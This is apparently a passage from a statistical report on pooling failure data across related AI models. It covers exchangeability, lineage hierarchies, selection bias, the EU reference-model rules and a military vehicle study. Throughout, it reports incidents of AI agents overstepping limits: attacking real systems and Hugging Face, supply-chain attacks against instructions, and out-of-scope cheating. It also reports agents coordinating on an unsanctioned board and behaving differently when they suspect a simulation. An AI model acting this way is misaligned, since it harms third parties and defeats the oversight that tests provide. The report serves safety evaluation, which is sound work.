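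Q fails less often than P both with tools and without them, yet more than twice as often overall. The same kind of reversal occurs in Lindley and Novick's medical example. It happens here because nine-tenths of Q's runs had tools and only a tenth of P's did. Each overall rate is an average of the rates in the two settings, weighted by the share of runs the tester scheduled in each. Fitting the regression to the four counts, with a separate u for each model, gives a factor of about 4.3 for tools and puts Q's rate at about 0.7 times P's in the same setting.

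The evidence that tools affect the failure rate is much stronger than the evidence that Q is better than P. If P's true failure rate with tools were 6%, Q's observed rate, P would still fail 8 or more times in 100 runs about a quarter of the time. If Q's true failure rate without tools were 2%, Q would fail at most once in 100 runs about 40% of the time.

The analyst needs to pool the counts from the setting in which the target will run. If the target will have no tools, those counts are 19 failures in 1,000 runs, or 1.9%. Pooling all the runs gives 81 failures in 2,000, or 4.1%, which is the rate for an even mix of runs with and without tools that nobody plans to use.

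However, separating the settings is only right if the tester decided which runs had tools. If instead both models could use tools on every task, and Q used them on 900 tasks and P on 100, then tool use is part of how each model behaves, like plant height in Lindley and Novick's other example. If the tasks were alike, someone choosing between the models should expect a failure rate of 5.5% from Q and 2.6% from P, and should choose P.

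### Few systems and many covariates

Regression with covariates works best with many systems, but analysts of AI models usually have few. A constant and five coefficients can fit six failure counts perfectly. Every u is then zero because there are as many parameters as systems, so the perfect fit is not evidence that the covariates fully explain the differences.

A covariate can also appear to explain differences between systems by chance. If a yes-or-no covariate has no effect on failure and splits the six models three and three, the chance that the three models with the most failures all fall on the same side is 1 in 10. With seven independent covariates of this kind, the chance that at least one separates the models this way is 52%.

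The covariates of AI models also tend to rise together. Newer models are usually more capable, have more tools and work for longer without supervision. If all four features moved in step across the related systems, an analyst could estimate their combined effect from the data but not their separate effects. This does little harm if the target system fits the pattern. But if the target is a small new model with many tools, the prediction depends on how the analyst divides the combined effect among the features.

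An analyst's best option is to choose one or two covariates before seeing the counts and put informative priors on their coefficients. For instance, the prior for tool access might reflect a belief that it probably multiplies the rate by between 1 and 10. The omitted covariates go into u and widen its distribution.

### Predicting beyond the observed range

Suppose the related models scored between 40 and 60 on some capability test, with a mean of 50, and the target scores 80. If the estimated effect of capability on the log rate has a standard error of 0.05 per point, the 30-point gap between the target and the mean contributes a standard error of 1.5 to the target's predicted log rate. A 95% interval for the target's rate then extends by a factor of about 19 in each direction, before counting any other uncertainty. This calculation also assumes that the relationship stays linear above 60,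 where the related models provide no data.

AISI's testers judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and AISI admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

Release order makes the problem unavoidable because the system that most needs an estimate is usually the newest. In July, Anthropic noted that of the three models in its incidents, only the most recent had stopped after recognising that its target was real. The company thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time.

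Anthropic then compared its models more systematically and found that biased reasoning, its term for reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on, had generally declined across its released models, with Claude Mythos 5 as an outlier. In a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. But an analyst extrapolating from the decline in earlier models would have expected Mythos 5 to do better than them, and it was the most prone of all the models tested to attack targets outside the exercise.

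Instead of fitting a straight line, an analyst can treat the changes between successive versions as exchangeable. If each change in the log rate has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the next version's rate is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in each direction, and the rate four versions ahead by a factor of about 7. The analyst would still learn from the old versions, but less with each release.

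### Rules for using another system's record

Institutions that rely on comparisons between systems have had to write down which differences matter. The European Union has done this for AI models in a voluntary code that helps developers comply with its AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rules on comparison are in Appendix 2 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers risks from the most advanced models, such as large-scale cyberattacks.

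A developer first needs a "safe reference model". A model can qualify if it has gone through the full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and a report was sent to the EU's AI Office. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. In either case, the developer must know enough about the model's design and behaviour and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Appendix 2 sets no minimum amount of use, so an older model can serve as a reference regardless of how many times it has been run.

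A second model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk on three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, apart from negligible error and minor increases that don't matter.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities (the model's behavioural tendencies) or safety mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect a material increase.

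The developer must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but the appendix gives no figure for it. If a model qualifies, its developer can skip parts of the assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months either to find another reference or to complete everything it had skipped. This is a sensible rule for borrowed evidence, because doubts about the reference also apply to every model that relied on it. Still, a model can remain in use for up to six months based on a comparison that is no longer valid.

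These conditions amount to a judgement that the new model is no worse than the reference, which differs from exchangeability. A much weaker model with no tools could meet all three, although an analyst would forecast fewer failures from it and it would fail the label-swap test. In that sense the rule is less demanding than exchangeability, but it justifies carrying over only an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate. If the reference had 3 failures in 10,000 runs (an invented count), the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 0.0008. The same bound would apply to the new model, but the analyst would not know how far below it the true rate was. Exchangeability also does not imply "no worse". If an analyst judges two systems exchangeable and rules out exactly equal rates, the new one has an even chance of having the higher rate.

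Relying on capability scores is the weak point, because benchmarks can show that a model is no more able to do harm but not that it is no more inclined to. The internal research model in Anthropic's incidents was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, yet Anthropic judged its behaviour less worrying. The third condition mentions propensities, but only known differences count. It doesn't name tool access, so a developer would have to consider that under the first condition or as one of the "other reasonable grounds".

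Stuart Pocock's *The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials* (1976) gives a stricter list of conditions for using the untreated or conventionally treated patients from an earlier trial to supplement the control group of a new one. The earlier patients must have received the same precisely defined treatment as the new controls, in a recent study with the same admission rules and method of evaluation. They must be comparable to the new patients in important characteristics, and the same organisation must have run both studies with largely the same investigators. There must also be no other sign that the results would differ.

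Pocock's conditions guard against errors in both directions. In a trial, historical controls who did unusually well would hide a treatment's benefit, and controls who did unusually badly would exaggerate it, so neither error is safe. He also gave more weight to how researchers produced the data, which the EU's three conditions hardly cover. Even for groups that met all his conditions, his calculation included an unknown difference between them, centred on zero, with a variance that the investigators had to choose. This difference plays the same role as u.

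European railways use a rule closer to the EU's code for AI. Under Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013, a company making a significant change to a railway can justify it by comparison with a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for acceptance. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. If the new system deviates from the reference, the company has to show by other means that it is at least as safe. This too is a "no worse" judgement, but it relies on a service record and takes conditions of use into account, so a signalling system's record in a dry tunnel isn't enough to justify installing an identical system on an exposed coast.

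### Systems that entered the data by failing

The label-swap test assumes that the analyst can hide the failure counts. This is impossible if a system is in the data because it failed. An analyst who learns only that model A comes from an incident report and model B from a routine test already knows that A has at least one failure.

When only systems that have failed become public, the estimated failure rate is too high, and the error is largest for the rarest failures. If many models each have a true rate of 0.0005 and complete 1,000 runs, about 39% of them will appear, with an average of 1.27 failures each, so the estimated rate will be 2.5 times the true one. If the true rate is 0.00001, only 1% will appear, and the estimate will be a hundred times too high. An analyst who knows the number of runs and the rule for inclusion can correct for this. Adding a covariate for "came from an incident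 report" doesn't help, because that group has no failure-free systems to compare.

For most of the 2026 incidents, we lack even the number of runs. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. About 700 agents attacked the company and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which drew on a review by the research institute METR. Dividing 700 by 1,200 would not give a failure rate, because the 1,200 are only the agents that used the board, not all those that could have. The agents were also communicating, so the 700 are closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones. The model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it is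 doubtful that it is similar enough to any public model for their data to be pooled.

Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Its first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six that had broken into real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. That review missed a batch of transcripts, which turned out to contain a seventh. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 although they describe almost the same failures, and neither denominator is the number of cybersecurity runs that had an open connection and could have failed in this way. Searching the clean runs too was still worthwhile. Other developers may have had no such failures or may not have looked, so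 an analyst can't record their count as zero.

AISI's August report covers 122 runs of one challenge on seven models, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run and all the others came from Mythos 5, so the failure rates were 9 in 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 in 44 for the other five models together. An analyst can compute bounds from these rates, but the runs were not alike or independent. Some prompts were misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. One agent also left accounts and instructions on a public site, which later agents found and used, so a failure in one run made failures in later runs more likely.

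This test was also selected, because AISI published these numbers after something had gone wrong. AISI has since begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed. Until the evaluations without such behaviour are counted too, 10 in 122 is only the rate in a test that became public because of its failures.

An analyst who wants to pool data should use systems that would have been included regardless of their results, such as every model that one institute tested on one challenge in a given year. Incident reports are more useful for choosing covariates, because they describe in detail the tools and instructions that models had when they failed and the safeguards that were missing.

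## Arranging systems by lineage in nested groups

The covariate regression includes a term, u, for each system's unexplained difference and treats the u's as draws from one distribution. This assumption fits poorly when some systems are closely related, such as models that share base weights. Analysts handle this by grouping systems by lineage (which models came from which) and judging exchangeability separately within and between groups.

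### Exchangeable within groups only

De Finetti described the within-group judgement, which statisticians call partial exchangeability, in 1938. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) quotes his example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, an analyst may judge all the tosses exchangeable. If they are completely different, the tosses form two separate sequences, and neither affects the forecast for the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one coin affect the forecast for the second, but less directly than the second coin's own tosses do.

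For AI models, the groups could be families, each containing the models made from one set of base weights. Suppose the analyst tests each model once and records a pass or a failure. Under partial exchangeability, swapping two models in the same family changes no probability, but swapping models from different families may. If every family could grow without limit, the probability of a particular record in which k_j of the n_j models in family j fail is

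∫ ∏ⱼ pⱼ^(kⱼ) (1 − pⱼ)^(nⱼ − kⱼ) dμ(p₁, …, p_M).

Each of the M families has its own failure rate, and the results are independent once the rates are known. The mixing distribution μ covers all the rates jointly. (For families of limited size, *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (2016) gives an exact version that allows negative weights, as Kerns and Székely's does for a single group.)

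How much we can learn about one family from another depends on the joint distribution of their failure rates, which partial exchangeability barely constrains. As an invented example, suppose families A and B each have a failure rate of 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The forecast probability of failure for any model is then 0.3. The table gives the forecasts after one model in family A fails.

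| Analyst's belief about the two rates | Next model in A | Next model in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always equal | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Equal with probability 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Independent | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Always different | 0.43 | 0.17 |

All four beliefs satisfy partial exchangeability. The analyst pools the families completely under the first belief and not at all under the third. Test results provide little evidence for choosing among the beliefs, because two families provide only one pair of rates, however many models the analyst tests.

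Fortini and Petrone show that forecasts using every group's record have an average squared error no greater than that of forecasts using one group's record alone. But the average is over the analyst's own joint distribution, so pooling can still make forecasts worse if the analyst has chosen that distribution badly.

### Judging the groups exchangeable too

To get a usable model, analysts usually also judge the groups exchangeable, meaning that swapping two whole families, members included, would not change any probability. In Fortini and Petrone's clinical trial example, an analyst can judge hospitals exchangeable if they all give the same treatment, but not if they give different doses. As with single systems, analysts put known differences between AI families into the regression before making this judgement.

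If the list of families could also be extended indefinitely, de Finetti's theorem applies to families as it did to single systems. The families' rates are then independent draws from an unknown common distribution, which gives the nested hierarchy.

It rules out the last row of the table, because three families can't all have different rates when only two rates are possible. The other three rows remain, so the analyst still has to decide how strongly the families resemble each other, and in a nested model expresses that decision through the variances.

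### Levels for AI models

The lineage of an AI model has at least four levels. The top level is the developer and its training recipe, and the second is the sets of base weights produced with that recipe. Each set of base weights can be the starting point for several post-training runs, which train the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The developer can then deploy each post-trained model in several configurations, with different tools, instructions and safeguards.

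For the levels down to the post-training run, the analyst can write

log(rate) = m + a + b + c.

Here m is the average log rate, or the value that the covariates predict. The term a is the effect of the developer and recipe, b is the effect of the base weights, and c is the effect of the post-training run. (This b is not one of the regression's coefficients.) These three effects replace the single u, and each is a draw from a distribution with mean zero and its own variance. Models from one recipe share a, and models from one set of base weights share both a and b.

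The deployed configuration adds a fourth effect, d, with a fourth variance. Known features of the configuration, such as tool access, belong among the covariates, and d accounts for the remaining differences between configurations. If the analyst has only one configuration for each post-training run, the data can't separate c from d, so one term has to represent both.

Suppose the variances of a, b and c are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1. These values are invented, and the values for real models would have to be estimated from data. Two models with the same base weights share a and b, so their log rates have a correlation of 0.8. Two models from the same recipe but different base weights share only a, so their correlation is 0.5. Models from different developers have a correlation of 0.

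### What one failure changes

A failure on a single run is evidence about every effect behind the model's rate. If the effects follow normal distributions, one failure raises the expected value of each effect by that effect's variance, which is 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. The model's expected log rate therefore rises by 1, that of a sibling with the same base weights by 0.8, and that of a model sharing only the recipe by 0.5.

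Runs without failures lower the estimates. Suppose a typical model fails once in 1,000 runs. The table compares the effect of 1,000 runs of one model without a failure to the effect of a failure on its first run. Each figure is the factor by which the central estimate of a rate (e raised to the average log rate) changes.

| Model whose rate the analyst estimates | One failure | 1,000 clean runs |
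| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested model | 2.7 | 0.51 |
| Same base weights, different post-training | 2.2 | 0.58 |
| Same recipe, different base weights | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| Different developer | 1 | 1 |

The last row applies only when the analyst knows m. Usually m is uncertain, and then results from one developer's models also shift the forecasts for other developers' models.

The variances also limit how much data from related systems can narrow an estimate. Suppose the analyst has tested enough post-training runs of one set of base weights to know a and b almost exactly. A new post-training run of the same weights still has its own c, with variance 0.2, so a 95% interval for its rate extends by a factor of 2.4 in each direction. The factor is 4 for new base weights from a well-studied recipe and 7 for a new developer. To narrow these intervals, the analyst has to run the new model itself.

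Estimating the variances is harder than using them, because each developer supplies only one draw of a, however many models it has released.

### How many systems a family is worth

Statisticians measure the loss from relatedness with an effective number of systems. Suppose n models come in families of k, and that log rates have the same variance σ² for every model, a correlation of r within a family and no correlation between families. Each model then correlates with k − 1 others, so the variance of the average log rate is

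σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/n.

If the models were all unrelated, the variance of the average would be σ²/n. Because some are related, the average is as uncertain as one from n/(1 + (k − 1)r) unrelated models.

With a within-family correlation of r = 0.8, twelve models in three families of four count as 12/3.4, or about 3.5, independent models. Twelve models in one family count as 12/9.8, or about 1.2, and adding more members to that family can never raise its count above 1/0.8, or 1.25.

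This makes models from new families more worth testing. With three families of four models, a thirteenth model from an existing family raises the effective number by about 0.01, while one from a new family raises it by 1.

The effective number measures how much information the models provide about m, and so about a target from another family. Models from the target's own family are much more informative. If the analyst knows m and the variances, learning one sibling's rate exactly removes 64% of the variance in the target's log rate. Four siblings remove 75% and twelve remove 78%, and no number removes more than 80%, so the first few provide nearly all of the evidence. Twelve siblings are therefore very good evidence about a thirteenth, even though they count for hardly more than one system when the target is from another family.

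The formula also treats each model's rate as known. If the analyst has only a few failures per model, extra siblings help average out chance variation in the counts, so they are worth somewhat more than the formula implies.

### Eight vehicles on one chassis

*Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, by Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, shows how pooling affects real failure data within a single family of U.S. Army vehicles, the Stryker. The Stryker is a wheeled armoured vehicle whose infantry carrier is the base for ambulances, mortar carriers, mine-clearers and other variants. The study analysed 2003 tests of eight variants. Two of the researchers worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the U.S. Department of Defense.

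The Army required the vehicles to average at least 1,000 miles between system aborts, failures that take a vehicle out of service or keep it from entering service. The vehicles went through developmental tests, which are usually long and controlled, and then a two-week operational test with soldiers as operators. The Department's standard analysis used only the operational test and treated each variant separately, without pooling. But four of the eight variants had two aborts or fewer in that test, and the ambulance had none.

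Dickinson and colleagues gave each variant j a typical distance between aborts, η_j, and treated the eight values as draws from a common distribution. They expected reliability to drop under field conditions, so they set the operational distance to δη_j, with the same δ for every variant. They assumed distances between aborts followed a Weibull distribution, which allows the chance of an abort to change with the miles driven since the last one. The table gives miles between aborts in the operational test for four of the variants, with 95% intervals.

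| Variant | Developmental test | Operational test | No pooling | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infantry carrier | 39 aborts in 61,623 miles | 35 in 29,982 | 857 (616–1,230) | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Commander's vehicle | 11 in 24,160 | 1 in 8,494 | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Engineer vehicle | 35 in 25,095 | 13 in 3,771 | 290 (170–545) | 608 (344–1,043) |
| Ambulance | Not tested | 0 in 1,967 | At least 657 | 2,529 (751–7,245) |

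Pooling gave the commander's vehicle the most realistic estimate. No single commander's vehicle had driven more than about 2,000 miles in the operational test, so an average of 8,494 miles between aborts was hard to believe. But data from related vehicles probably contributed little to the correction. The commander's vehicle had 12 aborts in 32,654 miles across its own two tests, or one every 2,721 miles, which is already close to the pooled figure.

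The ambulance's estimate depended much more on the other variants. It had a point estimate only because the model treated its η as another draw from the family's distribution. The upper limit of its pooled interval is nearly ten times the lower limit, and the interval includes the 1,000-mile requirement, so the Army still could not tell whether the ambulance met it. The lower limit rose only from 657 to 751 miles, though the two limits aren't strictly comparable because the first is a one-sided bound.

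Pooling may have made the engineer vehicle look more reliable than it is. Its operational data alone put it clearly below the requirement, while the upper limit of its pooled interval is just above 1,000 miles. Dividing miles by aborts gives 717 miles per abort in its developmental test and 290 in its operational test, a drop of about 60%. The model assumed the same drop for every variant and estimated it at 17%. The engineer vehicle carries extra equipment, including a mine plough and a trailer with a lane-marking system. If soldiers had more trouble with this equipment than the developmental testers did, the pooled estimate is too high. Thirteen aborts are too few to tell whether this happened, but a label-swap test between the engineer vehicle and the ambulance would have revealed the possibility before anyone saw the data.

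Two accounts of the study also differ on the prior for δ. The case study's prior let reliability rise or fall between the tests, and the analysis gave a 17% probability that it had risen. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, describe a version whose prior only lets reliability fall. They say their analysis relies heavily on the common chassis to justify combining the variants. A common chassis is a good reason to expect similar trouble with wheels and suspension, but a weaker one for equipment that only one variant carries.

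In an analysis of a hypothetical future family of vehicles, Fronczyk and colleagues give each combination of vehicle and failure mode, such as brakes or the fuel system, its own rate. An analyst of AI models could likewise give each combination of model and kind of failure its own rate. Shared base weights may be a good reason to pool the rates at which models reveal passwords, but a poor reason to pool the rates at which they misuse a tool that only one of them has.

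### Where the tree breaks

The Stryker variants were not purely nested, because seven of them went through both tests. AI models do not fit a tree in more ways. A developer can distil another developer's model by training a new model on its outputs, so the new model has the weights of one family and some of the behaviour of another. Developers can also merge two models by combining their weights, which gives the result two parents. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, found that merged language models are often more popular than their parents. Models in separate families may also have learned from much of the same public text.

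Shared training data makes families less independent than the tree suggests. If models in different families have a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0, the twelve models in three families provide as much evidence as 2.1 independent systems, instead of 3.5, about a target trained on other data. The correlation between families does no harm when the target was trained on the same data, because the target resembles the models in the same way.

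When systems can be grouped in two ways and neither grouping nests inside the other, the analyst can use crossed effects. Suppose a developer applies four post-training datasets to each of three sets of base weights, making twelve models. The analyst can write log(rate) = m + b + t + c, where m is the same for all twelve models, b depends on the base weights, t on the dataset, and c on the particular model. A failure then raises the forecasts for the three other models with the same base weights and for the two others with the same dataset. Some datasets must appear with more than one set of base weights, or the analyst can't tell whether a high failure rate comes from the weights or the data.

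For longer lineages, the analyst can let the covariance grow with shared ancestry, as biologists do when they compare related species. Each stage of training adds an independent change to the log rate, with its own variance, and the covariance of two models' log rates is the total variance of the stages they share. For example, if the stages up to the base weights contribute a variance of 0.5 and each later round of fine-tuning adds 0.2, two models fine-tuned separately from the same intermediate model, one round after the base weights, have a covariance of 0.7. Two models that share only the base weights have a covariance of 0.5. The nested model is the special case in which every lineage has the same number of stages.

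Merged models fit this scheme if the analyst assumes that a merged model inherits half of each parent's effects, which halves its covariance with each parent's relatives. But averaging two models' weights doesn't necessarily average their failure rates, so this assumption needs testing on merged models with long records of their own.

### Reconstructing missing lineages

All these structures require a known lineage, and public records are incomplete. The Atlas study found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a parent listed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses Hugging Face records of 1.86 million models and reports that models in the same family resemble each other significantly. It measures resemblance from metadata and developers' published descriptions, so it isn't evidence that models in the same family fail at similar rates.

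Researchers have therefore tried to infer lineage from how models behave. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it gives to that task's training examples, and that models later fine-tuned from it inherit the increase. A child should therefore give clearly higher probability than its parent to one task's examples and about the same probability to the other tasks' examples. The method scores every ordered pair of models on how well it fits this pattern and finds the tree with the highest total score.

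They tested the method on 25 family trees that they had built from three pretrained models. With the original training examples, it found the correct parent for 74% of models, compared with 62% for a method based on similar outputs. With other examples of the same tasks, the figures fell to 56% and 51%. Choosing a parent at random would succeed about 17% of the time in most of the trees. A method with access to the weights recovered every link, though not its direction, so the developer or anyone else with the weights can identify these links far more reliably than an outsider.

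These results are about tracing steps within a family. The method assumes that the analyst knows the original pretrained model, has every model in the tree, and has a list of all the fine-tuning tasks. For pooling, it often matters more which family a model belongs to, since a mistake there puts it in the wrong group. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the probabilities they give to a single token, a word or piece of a word. Assigning each of 163 models to the family of its nearest neighbour was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Dividing all the models into 19 clusters recovered the documented families only weakly.

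An analyst may not need to know the true lineage tree. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) calculated distances among 111 open and 45 closed models from the similarity of their outputs, and found that the distances predicted scores on standard benchmarks. The covariance between two models could therefore depend on measured similarity instead of recorded ancestry, and similarity would also capture some effects of distillation. But benchmark scores reflect common successes and errors, and models with similar scores may still differ in how often they do something rare and harmful.

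### The same prompts for every model

Tests can also create a crossed structure. If every model gets the same 1,000 prompts, run 17 uses the same prompt for each model, and a failure by one model suggests that the prompt is hard for the others. If each model gets its own random prompts, run 17 of one model has no special connection with run 17 of another, and the runs are nested within models.

The results then form a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. The analyst may be willing to reorder the rows or the columns, but not to swap individual cells, because that would separate results from the same model or the same prompt. This judgement is row-column exchangeability. The corresponding version of de Finetti's theorem is the Aldous–Hoover theorem, which Gavalakis and colleagues mention among the extensions of the original result. For a table that could grow without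 limit in both directions, it represents the result for model i on prompt j as

X_ij = f(α, ξ_i, η_j, ζ_ij).

The four inputs are independent random numbers, one each for the whole table (α), the model (ξ_i), the prompt (η_j), and the cell (ζ_ij). In practice, analysts often use an additive version, with a model effect and a prompt effect on a logarithmic scale. If the models come from several families, the analyst should also group the rows by lineage.

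Ignoring the fact that models were tested on the same prompts can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose 1% of all possible prompts make every model in a family fail, and no other prompt makes any of them fail. A sample of 1,000 prompts will include about 10 that cause failures. If six models take the same 1,000 prompts, there will be about 60 failures in 6,000 runs, and an analyst who treats the runs as independent will estimate the standard error of the failure rate at 13% of the rate. The correct figure is about 31%, because the test contains only about ten prompts that cause failures, each counted six times. If each model had its own sample of 1,000 prompts, 13% would be correct. Shared prompts are better for comparing two models, because neither gets an easier set.

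An additive model can also miss large interactions between system and test. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) fitted crossed effects to the accuracy of seven language models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. On tests of understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning tests, the largest share, 46.3%, came from the interaction between model and benchmark, so the ranking of the models depended heavily on the benchmark. If failure rates behave in the same way, a model's good record on one set of tests is much weaker evidence about the next set than its average suggests.

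Their statistical model also gives each of the seven language models an independent effect, although the seven come from only four providers, three of which supplied two each. If the effects of two models from the same provider had a correlation of 0.8, the seven would count as about 4.3 independent models.

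## Whether AI models that share base weights or a training recipe count as exchangeable

A nested model requires an estimate of how similar the failure rates of related AI models are, and there is some evidence from studies of this. From most to least closely related, the systems can be deployments of the same weights, fine-tunes of the same base model, retrainings of the same recipe with new seeds, successive models from one developer, or models from different developers. Very few of the studies counted rare failures in ordinary use. Most measured wrong answers on standard tests or bad behaviour that researchers deliberately provoked, so they are more useful for judging which assumptions are reasonable than for estimating the variances.

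### Failing equally often and failing for the same reason

Two models can fail equally often for different reasons. Suppose models A and B each fail on 1% of prompts (an invented figure). If they fail on the same prompts, they fail together on 1% of prompts, but if their failures are independent, they fail together on 0.01%. Models can also share a cause of failure but fail at different rates. For example, model C might fail on 10% of prompts and model D on 1%, with C failing on every prompt that D fails on.

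To pool failure data, the analyst has to judge, before seeing any counts, how far learning one model's failure rate would shift the forecast for another's. The variances for recipe, base weights and post-training express this judgment. Common causes of failure determine how much independent evidence a set of results contains, and they also matter when one model is used to check another's work.

A hidden defect in the base weights would raise the failure rate of every derivative, and the same prompts would trigger it in each one. Most other causes don't produce both effects as consistently, so similarity in failure rates and overlap in the prompts that trigger failures need separate measurements.

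### One set of weights in different deployments

Two deployments of one model have the same weights, so any lasting difference in their failure rates must come from their instructions, tools, safeguards, users' requests, or the amount of computation allowed per task.

Tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra, give an idea of how large the differences can be. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. It counted a failure when the model completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on and that was outside the scope of the test.

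After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its own test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers a simulation of the company's internal coding work. In July, AISI had looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. It defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the task's goal.

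| Test | What the evaluators counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's simulated cyber evaluation | Completed supply-chain attacks | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| AISI's July cyber evaluations | Attempts to cheat | 12.6% of tests | No figure |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | Flags of severity three or higher | 73 flags | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks |

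The percentages in the first row come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), and the cheating figure comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI published the scope results, and Sol ran without its production safeguards in those tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the flag counts.

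Sol's figures run from 6.3% to 48%, and if it performed as many coding tasks as Astra, its rate of serious flags was only about 0.13%. The evaluators counted different things, so the setting does not explain all of the differences. But the setting matters even when the same kind of failure is counted. Help Net Security reports that Astra attacked only occasionally after AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. In other work published in 2026, AISI found that the phrasing of a user's message changes how sycophantic a model is, and that raising the limit on computation changes how capable it appears.

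Fixed weights do guarantee something. If two deployments send a model exactly the same input, including hidden instructions and tool descriptions, and draw its output in the same way, every possible reply has the same probability in both. The analyst can therefore assume one failure rate λ_t for each kind of input t and calculate a deployment's overall rate as

rate = Σ w_t λ_t,

where w_t is the share of the deployment's runs that are of kind t. As an invented example, let a model fail on 0.2% of file-editing tasks and 0.01% of questions. A coding assistant with 80% editing tasks would fail on 0.16% of runs, and a help desk with 10% editing tasks on 0.03%.

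Complete pooling is reasonable for runs of the same kind of task with the same tools, instructions and safeguards, and partial pooling is reasonable for other runs. A proven failure is also relevant to more deployments than a failure rate is. If a log shows that a model once deleted a file it was told to keep, the weights can produce that behaviour, and anyone who deploys the model with the ability to delete files has to allow for it.

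If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently as a result, test runs and real runs are not exchangeable, so pooling them isn't justified even when the weights and tasks are identical. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was simulated.

### Fine-tunes of one base

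Work on emergent misalignment is the best source on models that share base weights, because researchers have fine-tuned the same base models in many ways to study it. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns a narrow bad habit in fine-tuning, such as giving bad medical advice, and also behaves badly on unrelated prompts.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models, fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data respectively. Each answered 168 prompts from outside its training topic eight times, giving 1,344 answers per model. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the finance model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%. The standard deviation of these rates is about 0.15 of their mean, so their variance on the logarithmic scale is about 0.02, a tenth of the invented variance of 0.2 used for post-training runs.

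Eight answers to the same prompt are not independent. If all 1,344 answers were independent, the finance model's rate would be more than four standard errors above the medical model's. If each model always gave the same kind of answer to a given prompt, the effective sample size would be 168, and the gap would be about one and a half standard errors, before allowing for all three models having answered the same prompts.

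The bigger problem is selection, because the experimenters made these three models to study misalignment. A sibling fine-tuned on ordinary customer-service conversations has the same lineage, but nobody would forecast a 30% rate for it. The label-swap test would separate it from the others, so the kind of fine-tuning data has to be a covariate.

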